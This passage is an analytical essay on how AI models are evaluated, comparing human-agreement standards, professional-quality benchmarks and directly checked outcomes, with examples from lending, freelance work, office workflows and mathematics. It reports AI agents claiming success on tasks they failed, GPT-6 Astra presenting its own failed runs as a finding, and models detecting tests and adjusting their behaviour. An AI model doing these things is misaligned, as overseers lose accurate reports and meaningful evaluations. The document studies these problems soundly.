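Someone alarmed by that might prefer to stop after the imitation stage. People would then have some idea of what to expect from the model, since its answers would resemble things people already write. But the model would also keep people's shared mistakes, and Silver and colleagues note that human data may cap a system's performance. Wollowski (2024) notes in a summary of their paper that expert data can also be expensive or unreliable.

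In lending, both copying human decisions and training on results call for caution. Much of the evidence on language models in finance measures only their agreement with people, so it can't show whether they pick the right borrowers. But a model trained on a simulated lender's profits might find ways of making money that no real bank would accept.

To test how well a language model judges borrowers, a bank could remove the managers' ratings and comments and the later outcomes from old loan files, give the files to the model, and compare its predictions with the ratings and the outcomes. The bank would have to use loans the model couldn't have read about in training.

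### Hiring standards as a test

Testers of general-purpose models also have to choose a criterion. They can check whether a model gives the answer that human graders chose, or whether its work is as good as a professional's. The second criterion leaves more room for unusual answers, because a model can design a logo very different from the professional's and still satisfy the client. But it still relies on a person's opinion. For some tasks, testers can avoid this by checking a result directly, such as whether a program runs or a borrower repays.

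The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents' work with that of professionals on 240 freelance projects in fields such as product design (Tech Brew, 2025). Human evaluators decide whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for those projects, according to Scale AI, which helped to create the index. The whole set was worth more than $140,000, so the agent completed just over 1% of the work by value.

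Scale AI found that 45.6% of the failed submissions weren't up to a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, including truncated videos and empty folders. The index's lead researcher, Mantas Mazeika, told Tech Brew that things could look very different in five years. They already looked very different a year later, when Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

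The research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard, the one it expects of its own employees. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from its work, ranging from graphic design to research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*), each model received about as much context as a new hire would and had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to grade an employee. They call this a failed task because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was studying.

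By November there were newer models, and Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but a model can average that high and still fail every task. If a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 82% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all 20 only about 2% of the time.

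A bank could draw opposite conclusions about Fable 5.2 from these results, because the model does more than two-fifths of the freelance projects well enough for a client but none of Epoch's tasks well enough for Epoch. The two tests differ in purpose as well as in their tasks. A client buying a single design can accept or reject it, while an employer who wants to hand over a whole job needs to know how often someone would have to correct the work.

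The choice of test also affects which model looks best. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-6.2 Astra then matched that score, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On Epoch's own work, however, Astra was 17 points behind.

Even the recorded failures need careful interpretation, because Epoch had removed one task, making a basic chart, from the October test. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch had partly automated this step because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. If testers drop tasks once models can do them, models will keep falling short on the test, however much of the original job they have taken over.

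### When agents mark their own work

Checking results directly also reveals that models often report success on tasks they have failed, which graders might miss. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* tests agents on office workflows, such as updating a sales record and notifying the right team. A program checks whether each required change took place, and the agent fails if even one is missing. In one analysis, GPT-5.4 had reported success on 84% of the tasks it failed, and Google's Gemini on 91%. Zapier sells automation software, and newer models have since replaced these, so the exact percentages matter less than the size of the gap between reported and actual success.

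A company that relied on the agents' own reports could badly overestimate how often they succeed. If GPT-5.4 failed half its tasks, reported success on 84% of those failures and correctly reported all its real successes, its reported success rate would be 92%.

Zapier sets a strict pass mark for its tasks but suggests using partial credit as the reward when training an agent on them. That makes sense, since an agent that passes no tasks would otherwise earn no reward to learn from. Partial credit would be a poor way to judge the finished agent, though, because a workflow that updates the record without notifying anyone may be worse than one that stops with an error.

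Owen and Bye tested whether leading models could do original research in machine learning. They asked agents to find a new training technique and compared its improvement with that of SDPO, a technique developed by human researchers that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best effort achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. The summary is subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", which suggests that judging such research by the agent's own report could be misleading.

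Direct checks can also mislead if a model recognises the test. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that models can detect when people are testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what the evaluator appears to want. A test may then accurately record what the model did but poorly predict what it will do in actual use.

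### Past the human standard

A human standard is most useful while models are below it. AlphaGo Zero agreed with professionals on 50% of moves, but a beginner would also disagree with them often, so people had to look at who won to tell whether it was better or worse than the professionals.

Comparing performance with a human baseline works for longer, but it too eventually stops distinguishing good models from better ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Even a later model that was twice as good could score barely any higher.

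A test can show that a model is better than the best people if it measures an outcome on a scale that continues past their results. In the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at the hardest difficulty, and the best model that Epoch tested wins 20%. The human figure is only a point of reference. If a model won 95%, the test would show that it was better than those players, and no one would have to decide whether its moves looked sensible.

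In mathematics, a proof can be correct even if no person could have found it. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Agreement with experts could not have served as the test, since no expert had a proof. The first version ran to 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Both versions establish the result, so the shortening must have served another goal, presumably to give people a better chance of understanding the proof.

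Most professional work has no such checker. Field reports that Hinton compared supervising a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising an adult. Developers can have other models do the grading, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer would need to test the graders on cases where people already know which answer is better, and hope that the graders are as reliable on harder cases.

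People can also judge whether a system is doing what they want when it does the work better than they can. A bank's managers may not know whether a model's estimate of 8% for a firm's default risk is better than their own 12%, and only later defaults across many similar firms could settle it. But they can still judge whether the bank should give up 560 in expected profit to fund a second supported firm, and no record of defaults would show that judgment to be wrong.
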